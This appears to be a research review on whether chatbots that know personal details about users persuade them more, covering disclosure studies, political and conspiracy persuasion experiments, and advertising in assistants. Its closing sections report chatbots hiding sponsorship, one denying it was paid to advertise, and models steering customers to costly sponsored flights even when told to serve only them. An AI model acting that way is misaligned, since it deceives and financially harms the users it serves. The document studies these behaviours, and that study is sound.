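People may also share more when they know where their words will go. Zufferey, Gaballah and colleagues (2025), in *'AI is from the devil.'*, surveyed people about the personal data they share with chatbots. *PrivacySIM* (2026), which reused the data, notes that people who ran a model on their own equipment reported sharing more in most categories. They may have felt more in control, or they may have been keener users with more to discuss.

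### What people reveal in ordinary chats

An operator may not need a special strategy to draw people out, because people reveal a great deal when they ask for help. Zaman and Garimella found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages from donated ChatGPT histories. A quarter of these disclosures concerned work or education, 19% lifestyle and habits, and 12% mood, personality or state of mind. About 8,000 messages contained account credentials.

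The typical user first disclosed something personal 14% of the way through their chat history. On average, people made 52% of their disclosures in the first half of their history, so they did not run out of things to reveal or become much more careful. But Zaman and Garimella looked only at the users' side of each chat, so they can't separate what people volunteered from what they said in reply to a question.

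Age accounted for 1.5% of the disclosures in these histories and ranked 16th of 20 categories, but it was among the details people most often gave in Zhan and colleagues' trial. The two studies covered different people and counted disclosures differently, but the contrast suggests that a chatbot has to ask for basic facts such as age, while people mention their jobs, habits and worries without being asked.

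Health is another common subject. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) classified 21% of 179,057 ChatGPT conversations as containing explicit personal health information, and 3.6% (about 6,500) as high in privacy risk. About 16% of the health disclosures involved current symptoms such as pain or a rash. Zaman and Garimella found that physical health made up only about 4% of disclosures, but they counted individual messages, and a long conversation can contain personal health information even if only one message mentions it.

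*Trust No Bot* (2024), an earlier paper, also found deeply personal disclosures in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots that people could use without an account. That anonymity may have encouraged this openness, but the ChatGPT histories show that people with accounts also confide a lot.

The people who confide most in chatbots may also be the easiest to hurt. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that using chatbots for companionship was associated with lower well-being, especially among people who disclosed more. The most revealing conversations often contained emotionally intense stories. Confiding in a chatbot may make people feel worse, or people who already feel bad may turn to one and tell it more. Either way, an operator who wanted to exploit users' distress would find much of it in the chat logs.

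### From disclosure to influence

Zhan and colleagues' participants may have been unusually forthcoming. They earned $4 for about 20 minutes, and each had completed at least 500 Prolific tasks with an approval rate of 98% or more, so they were used to answering researchers' questions. They may also have trusted a university more than they would trust an unknown company, although they said they would be about as willing to tell ChatGPT the same things.

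But many of them had no pressing problem to solve. *Tell me, what are you most afraid of?* likewise notes that its own participants gained nothing by disclosing. The homeowner with a broken boiler has a much better reason to answer questions about her house and budget.

The trial also lasted a single session. Over several weeks, a sympathetic chatbot might gain someone's trust, or its sympathy might become repetitive and start to look like a technique.

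The trial's main limitation is that nobody tried to use the information. The researchers counted details without judging how useful they were, so someone's age counted as much as their mother's opposition to a relationship. Basic facts may be of little use, since demographics barely improved the predictions in Park and colleagues' study. The direct chatbot could therefore have collected more details than the reciprocal one but fewer that would help it influence people.

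A reciprocal chatbot might learn that the homeowner lay awake last winter worrying about the baby in a cold house. A manufacturer's sales agent could open with that fear or with the running costs it would quote to anyone. Neither Zhan and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested whether the personal opening would work better.

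## Whether knowing a person makes persuasion stronger

Knowing that the homeowner dreads a cold house helps a manufacturer's sales agent only if an argument about warmth persuades her more than the argument the agent would use on everyone. The average benefit of such knowledge depends on how much people differ in their responses to the same arguments, and on how well the agent can predict who will respond to which.

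### The arithmetic of tailoring

An invented example shows how these quantities combine. Only two of its figures were measured, both of them correlations from the study by Peters and colleagues: 0.443 for a chatbot that set out to assess personality and 0.117 for an ordinary assistant.

The manufacturer has two messages: A, about running costs, and B, about warmth. Which one works better on a person depends on a trait *T*, say how much she cares about money compared with comfort. *T* follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. On a 100-point attitude scale, A beats B for a given person by

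*a* + δ*T*

Here *a* is A's average advantage across everyone, and δ (delta) is how strongly the response depends on the trait. If *a* is 0 and δ is 4, A works 4 points better on someone one standard deviation above average on the trait, and B works 4 points better on someone one standard deviation below.

The agent can't observe *T*. It has a prediction of *T*, which correlates with the true value at *r*, and it does best by sending A unless the prediction favours B. Compared with sending A to everyone, this raises the average effect by

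δ*r* · φ(*a*/δ*r*) − *a* · Φ(−*a*/δ*r*)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the share of the curve's area below that point. When *a* is 0, the formula shrinks to about 0.4 × δ × *r*. With δ at 4, the gains in points are:

| How well the agent predicts the trait | A and B equally good on average (*a* = 0) | A better by 2 points on average (*a* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
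| *r* = 0.117 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| *r* = 0.443 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| *r* = 1 (perfectly) | 1.60 | 0.79 |

Even perfect knowledge adds only 1.6 points when the messages are equally good on average, partly because half the people would have received the better message anyway. If message A is 2 points better on average, the agent needs strong evidence before it switches anyone to B, so at a correlation of 0.443 it switches only 13% of people.

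Knowing a person therefore helps only when people differ in which message works best on them. Suppose the message about running costs moves thrifty people by 12 points and everyone else by 8, while the message about warmth moves everyone by 5. The agent should send everyone the message about running costs, so it gains nothing by knowing who is thrifty.

The table also assumes that the agent adjusts for how weak its predictions are. An agent that didn't would switch too many people to B. With A 2 points better on average, the gain from tailoring would shrink from 0.11 points to 0.01 at a correlation of 0.443, and at 0.117 tailoring would lose 0.45 points. Personalisation can also backfire with real messages. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), donation appeals with false personalisation did worse than generic ones.

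A language model can write far more than two messages, which raises the possible gain from tailoring. Suppose the agent could choose among ten messages that were equally good on average, each suited to a different trait, and that any two differed in their effects as much as A and B do. If it predicted every trait with a correlation of 0.443, tailoring would add about 1.9 points. This gain would require people to differ in ten unrelated ways that all affected how they responded.

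People may not differ much in how they respond to political persuasion. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* cites Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, who concluded from 59 experiments that political advertisements have small effects regardless of who receives them.

### What a profile adds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports the largest test, which covered 19 language models, 707 political issues and about 77,000 British adults. In an opening survey, participants gave their opinion on an issue and their reasons for it. The researchers randomly chose whether the model would receive a profile based on those answers.

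They used the profiles in three ways. The simplest was to add the profile to the model's instructions. They also trained models on persuasive conversations, about half of which came with profiles. Finally, they trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict how much a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn the system drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. When the reward model also had the profile, the system chose among many messages for one particular person, much like the agent with ten messages.

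Across all three methods, personalisation added 0.43 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) of 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than 1 point in any experiment. The average persuasive conversation moved people by 9.4 points, so the profile contributed about a twentieth of the effect. Several other changes did more:

| Change | Added effect in points |
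|---|---|
| Giving the model a profile | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computation to train the model | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (open models) | 2.32 |
| Conversing instead of showing a 200-word message | 2.94 (GPT-4o), 3.60 (GPT-4.5) |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o | 3.50 |

Compared with some of these changes, the profile looks stronger than the table suggests. The reward model improved commercial models by only 0.63 points on average, perhaps because their draft replies were too similar for selecting among them to help much. Once a company has a profile, using it also costs little, so the company might do so even for a small gain.

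A smaller experiment seems to show a much bigger effect. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 Americans debate either another participant or GPT-4 for ten minutes, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In some debates the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent were 81.2% higher.

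That figure compares GPT-4 that had the six facts with a human opponent who didn't have them, so it combines the effect of debating GPT-4 with the effect of the facts. Without the facts, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9% over a human opponent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose 30% of people would reach a certain level of agreement after debating a human. The estimates imply that about 34% would reach it after debating GPT-4 without facts about them, and about 44% if GPT-4 had those facts. The increase from 34% to 44% is the effect of giving GPT-4 the facts.

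The original article reported that this step was statistically significant (P = 0.04), but the calculation was wrong. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports that the profile raised the odds by 48.7% over the same model without it, with a confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6% and a P value of 0.07. In the illustration, the 44% could be anything from 34% to 54%. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the profile helped, but it doesn't rule out a large benefit. Human opponents given the same six facts did no better with them, although they had only a few minutes to work out how to use them.

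Later work has confused the comparisons. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) correctly describes the 81.2% as a comparison with human persuaders who lacked personal data, but its sample-size calculation treats the figure as the increase in the probability of persuasion from personalisation. It also confuses odds with probability, which makes the effect look larger than it is: a rise from 30% to 44% increases the odds by about 83% but the probability by less than half.

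Their experiment also shows that a tailored message can fail to persuade. They gave 835 Americans texts on ten divisive issues. The persuasive texts that GPT-4 wrote to fit readers' profiles changed attitudes no more than neutral texts did. No group read untailored persuasive texts, so the experiment can't show whether the profiles helped, hurt or made no difference.

*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the debate study, reports that early tests of single written messages also had mixed results. Hackenburg and Margetts gave GPT-4 people's demographic and political details and found no significant gain from using them. Simchon and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite political advertisements to suit readers' Big Five traits, and the tailored versions were slightly more persuasive. In four studies with 1,788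 participants, Matz and colleagues found that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles were clearly more persuasive.

### Whether the profiles were too thin

A model may gain little from a profile because the profile contains little useful information. Yazan and colleagues point out that most studies tailor messages to people's opinions or demographics, and demographic facts barely improved predictions in Park and colleagues' interview study. Salvi and colleagues thought that personality traits or moral values would have made GPT-4 more persuasive than the six facts they gave it.

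However, the estimated effects don't consistently rise with the amount of information. Those six facts made up one of the least detailed profiles, yet they produced one of the larger estimates. The 77,000-person experiments used much more detailed profiles, including people's reasons in their own words, and found an effect of less than half a point.

The kind of information might matter more than the amount. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that researchers reach different results partly because they mean different things by personalisation. Matz and colleagues tailored messages to psychological traits, which may have more effect than age or employment status on which arguments appeal to someone. Knowing that a homeowner fears a cold house would probably help a sales agent sell her a heat pump more than knowing her party affiliation would.

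The results also depend on which outcome researchers measure. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* lists the work by Matz and colleagues among studies in which people perceived tailored messages as more persuasive. A person can find a message well suited to her and keep her opinion, so researchers who ask how convincing a message was may find a benefit from tailoring where researchers who measure attitudes before and after the message find almost none.

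Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, measured both outcomes but gave a chatbot a very different kind of information, drawn from people's heart rate and pupil size. Their 24 participants wore a virtual-reality headset that recorded these signals. Each person had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion the person had chosen to defend. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received measures of how much the signals had varied during the person's last turn. Participants did not learn until after the second conversation that the chatbot could read their signals.

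Before they knew, participants rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the signals. Across all four conversations, their opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position. They moved at least one point towards it in 53% of conversations with the signals and 26% of those without.

On a 100-point scale, the shift of 0.57 would be about 9.5 points, as much as an entire persuasive conversation achieved in the British experiments. The confidence interval runs from about 1 to 18 points, so the true effect could be far smaller. Small experiments that find a significant effect also tend to exaggerate it, because they would not have detected a modest one.

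The signals may not have caused the difference. When the chatbot received them, it also received instructions to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone, and the comparison conversations had neither. In a preliminary test, judges saw emotional adaptation in nearly all replies when the model had both signals and instructions, in 15% with the instructions alone, and in 3% with the signals alone. The combination changed the replies, but the main experiment cannot show that reading someone's body made the chatbot more persuasive, because it had no group with only the instructions.

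The chatbot also asked fewer questions when it had the signals. About 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% without them. Replies were limited to two sentences, so asking fewer questions left more room for argument, which could by itself have produced some of the difference.

### Facts that work on almost everyone

A profile would also add little if the best generic message already worked well on nearly everyone. In the formula, that means *a* is large compared with δ*r*.

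*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* supports this explanation. The researchers randomly assigned models to different persuasion strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values or supplying facts and evidence. Telling models to supply facts worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling them to be as persuasive as possible. Telling them to fit the case to the person's moral values, which depends on knowing something about the person, did worse than that simple instruction.

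Each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect produced by the researchers' changes to models, instructions and training. These associations don't establish that the claims caused the persuasion, because a change that adds claims to a conversation can also alter other things.

The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, it became more persuasive, even though the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. But a model told to fabricate information was no more persuasive than one told to supply facts.

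Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested the importance of facts by comparing models with skilled people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 professional canvassers. They tried to change people's views on British policies in text conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. Compared with a chat unrelated to politics, the debaters moved people by 8.3 points, the canvassers by 6.9 and the AI models by about 13.

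The models wrote nearly 300 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the models to roughly the debaters' speed and length, the models' average number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and their persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. The limited models did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place. These models could still respond to everything a person said, so that ability alone did not give them an advantage over the debaters.

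Human skill at drawing people out didn't seem to help much either. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they relied less on facts than on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and careful listening. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the others. But persuaders chose their own approach, so those who relied on listening may have differed from the rest in other ways, or met people who were harder to convince.

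Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why more claims persuade more people. Each claim might add a little, or a long list might make a case look strong whatever it contains. A long list might also be more likely to include the argument that a particular person finds convincing. If this third reason is right, a model that can offer 37 claims does not need information about which one will work, even though people may differ a great deal in what persuades them. The sales agent could mention both running costs and warmth, and the homeowner would pick out what mattered to her.

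How much a model can say might explain why profiles seem to matter more in some experiments than in others. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, and Wei and colleagues limited their chatbot to two per reply. With so little space, choosing the right argument should matter more. In the 77,000-person experiments, models could argue for up to ten turns, and the profile added little. But the experiments also differed in size, topic and method. A direct test would vary both reply length and the profile in the same experiment.

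The comparison with human experts is also limited because the persuaders were strangers to the people they tried to persuade. A friend or family doctor may be persuasive because people trust someone who knows them, and giving a stranger six facts about a person doesn't reproduce that relationship.

The effects of these conversations also faded. In the British experiments of 2025, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the later conversations, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect.

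### When people believe different things

The same facts can persuade a whole population about bus fares or immigration, because people are considering the same policy. But people believe different conspiracy theories, and evidence about the moon landings won't help persuade someone who thinks the government killed President Kennedy. A persuader therefore has to find out what a person believes before it can argue against it.

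In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that conversations with GPT-4 reduced participants' belief in conspiracy theories that the participants themselves had named. The effects in two experiments were 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations, which is very large for an attempt to correct such beliefs.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) looked for the cause by changing one feature at a time. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they found convincing and described the evidence for it. A model summarised the belief in one statement, and participants rated their confidence in that statement from 0 to 100 before and after the model tried to change their minds. The two experiments included 2,193 people who had described a conspiracy theory and rated it at least 50.

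Most changes made no substantial difference. The effect persisted when the researchers told people that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the conversation as a debate, or told the model to inform people without trying to persuade them. It also persisted when they roughly halved the length of the replies or replaced the conversation with a single message tailored to the person's belief.

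Of the changes tested, only telling the model to persuade without facts or arguments substantially weakened the effect. The researchers also analysed what the model wrote and how people explained their own change of mind. Larger changes were associated with factual argument, but not with rapport, storytelling or appeals to empathy.

Personal knowledge was therefore not enough by itself. A model without facts could still tell people their theory was false and appeal to them in other ways, but it persuaded them much less. This doesn't show whether the facts would have worked without the personal knowledge, because participants always explained their theory and evidence before the model tried to change their minds, and no group received a standard rebuttal that ignored what they had written.

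The facts may have worked because they answered each person's own reasons. Costello and colleagues suggest that the AI has an advantage because it knows enough about almost any conspiracy theory to answer those reasons, whereas a human would know the relevant evidence for only a few. If so, the AI would need both facts and knowledge of the person, because what a person says determines which facts are relevant.

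The result for shorter replies is weak evidence in the same direction. Halving the replies' length didn't noticeably reduce the effect on conspiracy beliefs, whereas limiting the models to the debaters' speed and length did reduce their effect on political attitudes. Perhaps fewer facts are enough when they address a person's actual reasons. But the limit in the political experiment was much stricter, because it cut replies to about a fifth of their length and made people wait for them. Costello and colleagues also designed their first experiment to detect a halving of the effect, so it could have missed a smaller reduction.

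The homeowner who believes heat pumps can't warm old houses is a similar case. The assistant could list every advantage of heat pumps without mentioning what stops her from buying one. If she tells it that her neighbour's house stayed cold with a heat pump, it can explain what might have gone wrong there and whether her house would have the same problem.

### What the comparison group already hears

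In the 77,000-person experiments, models with and without a profile could learn about participants from everything the participants wrote during the conversation. The 0.43-point result is therefore the benefit of receiving a profile in advance, on top of whatever the conversation revealed. For example, a participant who had explained her opinion in the opening survey could repeat that explanation in her first message, and the model without the profile would then have it too.

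A finding that profiles add little is therefore not a finding that learning about people adds little. The experiments compared different things:

| Experiment | What differed between the groups | What the model could learn in both groups |
|---|---|---|
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | Whether it received a profile | What the person said in the conversation |
| *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* | Whether it received six facts | What the person argued in the debate |
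| Costello and colleagues, second experiment | A conversation or a single message | The person's theory and reasons |
| Wei and colleagues | Whether it received body signals and instructions to use them | What the person said in the conversation |

Comparing a conversation with a fixed message comes closer to measuring responsiveness. In the British experiments, conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41% and 52% more persuasive, respectively, than 200-word messages from the same models. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* contrasts this result with those of smaller studies, including one by Argyle and colleagues that compared generic messages, tailored messages and six-turn conversations.

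Some of the advantage probably came from the models' ability to answer people's objections. But a conversation also takes longer than reading a short message, allows more arguments and keeps people thinking about the topic. The comparison can't separate these effects.

On conspiracy beliefs, by contrast, a single message was as effective as a conversation, possibly because the message already answered the person's reasons and the AI had little left to learn by talking to them. If so, conversations were more persuasive in the British experiments partly because the AI learned what people thought. But the two sets of experiments used different topics and models, and some of the 200-word messages in the British experiments may also have drawn on a profile.

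Asking people about their views is different from responding to them, and the British experiments tested it by instructing some models to use deep canvassing. In this method, the persuader first draws out a person's views at length and only then offers arguments. Human canvassers have used it to change attitudes durably, but the models instructed to use it were less persuasive than those simply told to be as persuasive as possible.

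This is the most direct evidence here on whether elicitation makes a model more persuasive, and it suggests that elicitation can make it less so. The likely reason is that questions use up turns. If a model persuades mainly by giving facts, asking questions for three turns leaves it fewer turns to give them. But the instructions changed both how much the model asked and when it began to argue, so the results can't show whether the answers were useful. The researchers also didn't train the models to ask good questions. A model that chose its questions by expected information gain might learn what it needed in one turn.

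An experiment could separate these effects by giving each version of an assistant the same number of facts. Suppose three versions try to convince homeowners that heat pumps can warm old houses. A scripted version sends everyone the same ten facts. A responsive version waits for each homeowner to speak, then picks ten facts that answer what she says. A questioning version asks what worries her before picking its ten. Comparing the scripted and responsive versions would measure how much responding adds, and comparing the responsive and questioning versions would measure how much asking adds.

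The researchers could also give half the assistants of each kind a profile of the homeowner. If the profile helped only the scripted assistants, that would mean conversation can replace a profile, because the homeowner supplies the same information herself. If it helped none of the assistants, the more likely explanation would be that the same ten facts work on nearly everyone.

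## Whether personal knowledge changes advice, purchases and donations

In studies of political attitudes, a profile added less than half a point. These studies don't show how personal knowledge affects choices, because people can change their opinion of a product without changing what they buy. The best product often depends on the buyer, so a profile may be more useful to a salesman than to a campaigner. The company that runs the assistant may also earn more from some of the buyer's choices than from others.

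### Advice when there is no right answer

In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, 240 American investors ranked three drug companies as long-term investments, discussed them with an AI, and ranked them again. The researchers chose real companies that a sensible investor could rank in any order, and hid their names. They decided in advance which order the AI would argue for, using each of the six possible orders equally often.

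The AI, which ran on GPT-5.4, used the same evidence and the same six stages in every conversation. The researchers varied only how it presented its case. Style personalisation matched its manner to the person's Big Five traits, so an extravert might get exclamation marks and emojis. Context personalisation gave it the person's age, job, income, household, location and values, and required it to connect every reply to a fact about their life. Sixty people received both kinds, sixty received only style personalisation, sixty received only context personalisation, and sixty received neither.

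| | Without context | With context | Without style | With style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 35.0% | 59.2% | 40.8% | 53.3% |
| Movement towards the AI's ranking (at most 4) | 0.98 | 1.48 | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| Rise in likelihood of investing in the AI's top stock (100-point scale) | 16.0 | 17.5 | 17.8 | 15.7 |
| Rating of the AI's response quality (1 to 7) | 5.92 | 5.86 | 5.90 | 5.88 |
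| Feeling of having been influenced (1 to 7) | 4.46 | 5.20 | 4.79 | 4.86 |

Context multiplied the odds that someone would change their ranking by 2.76 (confidence interval 1.62 to 4.68). The difference for style was smaller and could be due to chance, after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. The movement score counts how many places the stocks shifted towards the AI's order, and swapping two neighbouring stocks can add 2 points. Context added half a point on average, as much as if one more person in four had made such a swap.

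This effect looks much larger than the profile's effect in the British political experiments. This may be because a profile helps most when no option is clearly better for everyone, and the researchers had chosen stocks that met this condition. The AI also had to use the same evidence for everyone, so it couldn't persuade people by adding facts. Even without personalisation, it knew each person's first ranking and their reasons for it, and 26.7% of the people who received neither kind of personalisation changed their ranking.

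The result depends on how the researchers measured a decision. Participants also rated how likely they were to invest in each stock, and context made no detectable difference to those ratings. Personal details may therefore tip close decisions without making people much keener on the option they choose. Participants didn't have to invest any money, and they might have been more careful if they had.

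Context also had no significant effect on seven ratings of the AI, including its intelligence, its trustworthiness and whether its ranking was right. People did report feeling more influenced, so they had some awareness of it. A company that tracked only user satisfaction would miss this influence.

Less experienced investors felt more influenced than experienced ones (5.14 against 4.29 on the seven-point scale). They also changed their rankings more often (52.0% against 38.6%), which would mean that the people who most need advice are also easier to steer, but that difference wasn't significant after correction.

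### Personal details that add nothing to the argument

Yazan and colleagues found that personal details could make an assistant less persuasive. They told 407 people in Britain about a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget, then talked to an assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks.

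The assistant used the same prepared arguments with everyone. In some conversations it explained them through the person's job, studies or hobbies, and in some it was warm, with greetings, praise and emojis. The study measured persuasion as the fall in people's confidence in the experts on a 100-point scale.

The assistant with a neutral manner and no personal context was the most persuasive. Adding either personal context or warmth alone reduced its effect by about 7 points. Adding both reduced it by 3.6 points, a difference that could easily be chance. Yazan and colleagues suggest that a personal reference may fit a warm manner but seem out of place in a neutral one.

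Neither feature detectably changed the decision itself. With each assistant, between 54% and 60% of the people who first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. Of those who first rejected it, 9.5% switched to approval. Every group talked to an assistant, so the experiment can't show how many would have switched after only reading the counterarguments.

The two experiments' results may differ because the AI used personal information differently in each. In the stock experiment, a person's strongest value helped determine which consideration the AI put first. In the flood experiment, the AI used the person's background to draw analogies, which contained no information about the budget and made each reply about 21 words longer. Yazan and colleagues cite other research in which people agreed more with an AI's advice in two of three tasks when the explanations matched their own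 criteria for the decision.

Comparing a heat pump to the refrigerators the homeowner repairs might help her understand it, but wouldn't give her a reason to buy it. If the assistant knows that she dreads a cold house, that could affect which reason it gives first. The comparison between the experiments is only suggestive, because they also differed in topic, participants and the way the AI argued.

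### Donations

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* tested whether people would give money away, which is a more concrete test than ranking imaginary investments. In two experiments, with 658 and 642 Americans, each participant saw six short social media posts asking for donations to real cancer research charities. Participants could divide a bonus of only 10 cents among the charities and themselves.

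GPT-4.5 wrote half the posts and people wrote the rest. Some posts were generic appeals, and others were aimed at one of 24 types of reader, defined by age group, gender, politics and religiosity. An older, religious, right-leaning man might see one post written for people like him and another for young, secular, left-leaning women.

The first experiment found no significant benefit from personalisation, but people gave less in response to posts written for someone unlike them than to generic posts. In the second, people gave an average of 13.7% of the bonus in response to personalised posts, about a quarter more than the 11.1% they gave in response to generic ones. Mismatched posts did about as well as generic ones, at 11.0%.

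The AI's posts were the same in both experiments, so they can't explain the different results. The human writers changed from students and graduates trained in behavioural science to members of the public, who wrote the personalised posts for people like themselves. But the benefit of personalisation didn't differ significantly between human and AI posts, so chance may explain the discrepancy as well as anything else.

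The six charities also competed for the same 10 cents, so a personalised post could have taken money from another charity without making anyone more generous overall. A charity may care only about how much it receives, but testing whether AI can increase charitable giving would require an experiment in which each person saw only one kind of appeal.

Readers' opinions of the posts only partly matched their donations. In the second experiment, readers could like or dislike each post, and personalised posts did slightly better on this measure than generic ones, in line with the donations. But readers found GPT-4.5's personalised and generic posts about equally persuasive, rating them 4.93 and 4.94 out of 7.

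### Advertising in assistants today

People already ask popular AI assistants for advice, so the companies that run them don't have to find people to persuade, as charities and researchers do. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it was testing advertisements in ChatGPT, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, had already reported that Microsoft's Copilot and Quora's Poe were using people's chat histories to personalise advertisements.

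Assistants are also gaining access to more information. According to *Annie, Are You Okay?*, OpenAI introduced a personal finance service in ChatGPT in June 2026 that lets users connect their financial accounts and save "financial memories" to personalise later answers. The service gives the assistant information that advertisers would value, although it is not an advertising product.

An AI company can match an advertisement to the question someone has just asked, much as a search engine does, or to a profile built from months of chats. It can also use what it learns in chats to choose advertisements on its other services. It could do all of this even if it promised not to sell conversations to advertisers, because it could do the matching itself.

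Letting advertisers do more of the matching also creates a privacy risk. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) warns that advertisers who bid on individual queries may gain access to sensitive information that users have typed.

Where the advertisement appears also matters. *Advertising in AI systems* (2025) distinguishes static advertisements, which appear beside an answer and leave it unchanged, from generative ones, which the model writes into the answer. For example, a coding assistant might recommend commercial software when a free alternative would do. This kind of advertisement is harder to ignore than a banner because the user can't easily tell what the answer would have been without the sponsor.

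### Advertisements woven into answers

Tang and colleagues built a chatbot that wrote advertisements into its answers and tested it on 179 Americans. Participants used a version without advertisements, a version with unlabelled ones, or a version that marked them with a "Sponsored" link. Each version ran on either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. Participants thought the study was about the chatbot's personality.

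The system assigned the conversation to one of 576 topics, such as tourist destinations. It inferred the user's demographics, interests and personality from their messages, and updated this profile as they chatted. It then drew one of ten products for the topic at random, as a stand-in for an advertising auction, and told the model to mention it in the answer where relevant. The average conversation contained about eight advertisements.

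Many people didn't recognise the advertisements. Depending on the group, between 67% and 88% of those who received advertisements noticed products or brands, but fewer realised that these were advertisements. About half of the people whose chatbot used the "Sponsored" label didn't notice it, and only four clicked on it. Some mistook the links for sources. With GPT-4o, people rated the chatbot with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than the one without advertisements.

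People reacted differently once they suspected advertising. About 18 asked the chatbot about it or told it to stop. One participant complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise. Another found that it had inserted praise for Canva, a design program, into a cover letter. When the researchers later asked directly about advertising in chatbots, many participants called it manipulative or intrusive.

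Of the 119 people who received the advertisements, 27 asked the chatbot about the products. But the researchers didn't measure purchases, and they had no group that received untargeted advertisements, so the study can't show whether the profile made any difference. It is better evidence that people overlook advertisements in answers than that personal knowledge makes those advertisements work.

### When a sponsor pays and the user seems rich

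Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested whether models favour a sponsor or the user when their interests conflict. They set up 23 models as flight-booking assistants and encouraged, but did not require, them to favour airlines that paid a commission. When a simulated customer asked for a recommendation, the assistant could offer a cheap flight or an otherwise equivalent sponsored one at nearly twice the price.

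Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. On average, they recommended it 64.1% of the time when details in the request suggested that the customer was rich, and 48.6% of the time when the details suggested that the customer was poor.

Models varied widely in how often they recommended the sponsored flight. Claude 4.5 Opus averaged 28% and barely distinguished between rich and poor customers, while Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the flight to poor customers 80% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro recommended it to 74% of rich customers. The paper gives two figures for Gemini's recommendations to poor customers, 27% in the introduction and 0% in the results, but either would mean a large gap between rich and poor.

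Models treated rich and poor customers more differently when they reasoned before answering. They recommended the sponsored flight to rich customers about 17 percentage points more often than when they didn't reason. For poor customers, the recommendation rate fell by an average of 9 points, though that drop could be due to chance.

In a follow-up, the researchers told the models how much money the customer had and what commission the company would earn. They then estimated how much weight each model gave to the two sides, using this formula for the log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight:

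α + β · (*c*ₙ − *c*ₛ)/*w* + γ · *r* · *c*ₛ

Here *c*ₙ is the price of the ordinary flight, *c*ₛ the price of the sponsored one, *w* the customer's wealth and *r* the commission rate. α is the model's baseline tendency towards the sponsored flight. The weights β and γ measure how strongly the model responds to the customer's loss and the company's commission.

If the flights cost $400 and $750, the extra $350 is 35% of the wealth of someone with $1,000, but only 0.35% of the wealth of someone with $100,000. With a 10% commission, the company earns $75 from selling the sponsored $750 flight to either person. A model that gives any weight to the customer's loss will therefore steer the richer person to that flight more readily.

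Most models responded to the customer's loss, and less consistently to the size of the commission, so they may charge the rich more out of crude consideration for the poor. But the rich customer gets nothing for the extra $350, and the model is using what it has inferred about her to decide how much it can cost her.

Some results are hard to explain as consideration for the customer. When the customer could afford only the cheaper flight, the models still recommended the expensive one 21.4% of the time. When told to act only in the customer's interest, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than they did without that instruction, at rates above 90%.

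In another experiment, customers asked to book a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative in 88% of cases. The researchers found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers, but when models mentioned a sponsored flight, they didn't disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. GPT-5.1 with reasoning described the sponsored flight more favourably than the requested one to 18% of poor customers and 43% of rich ones.

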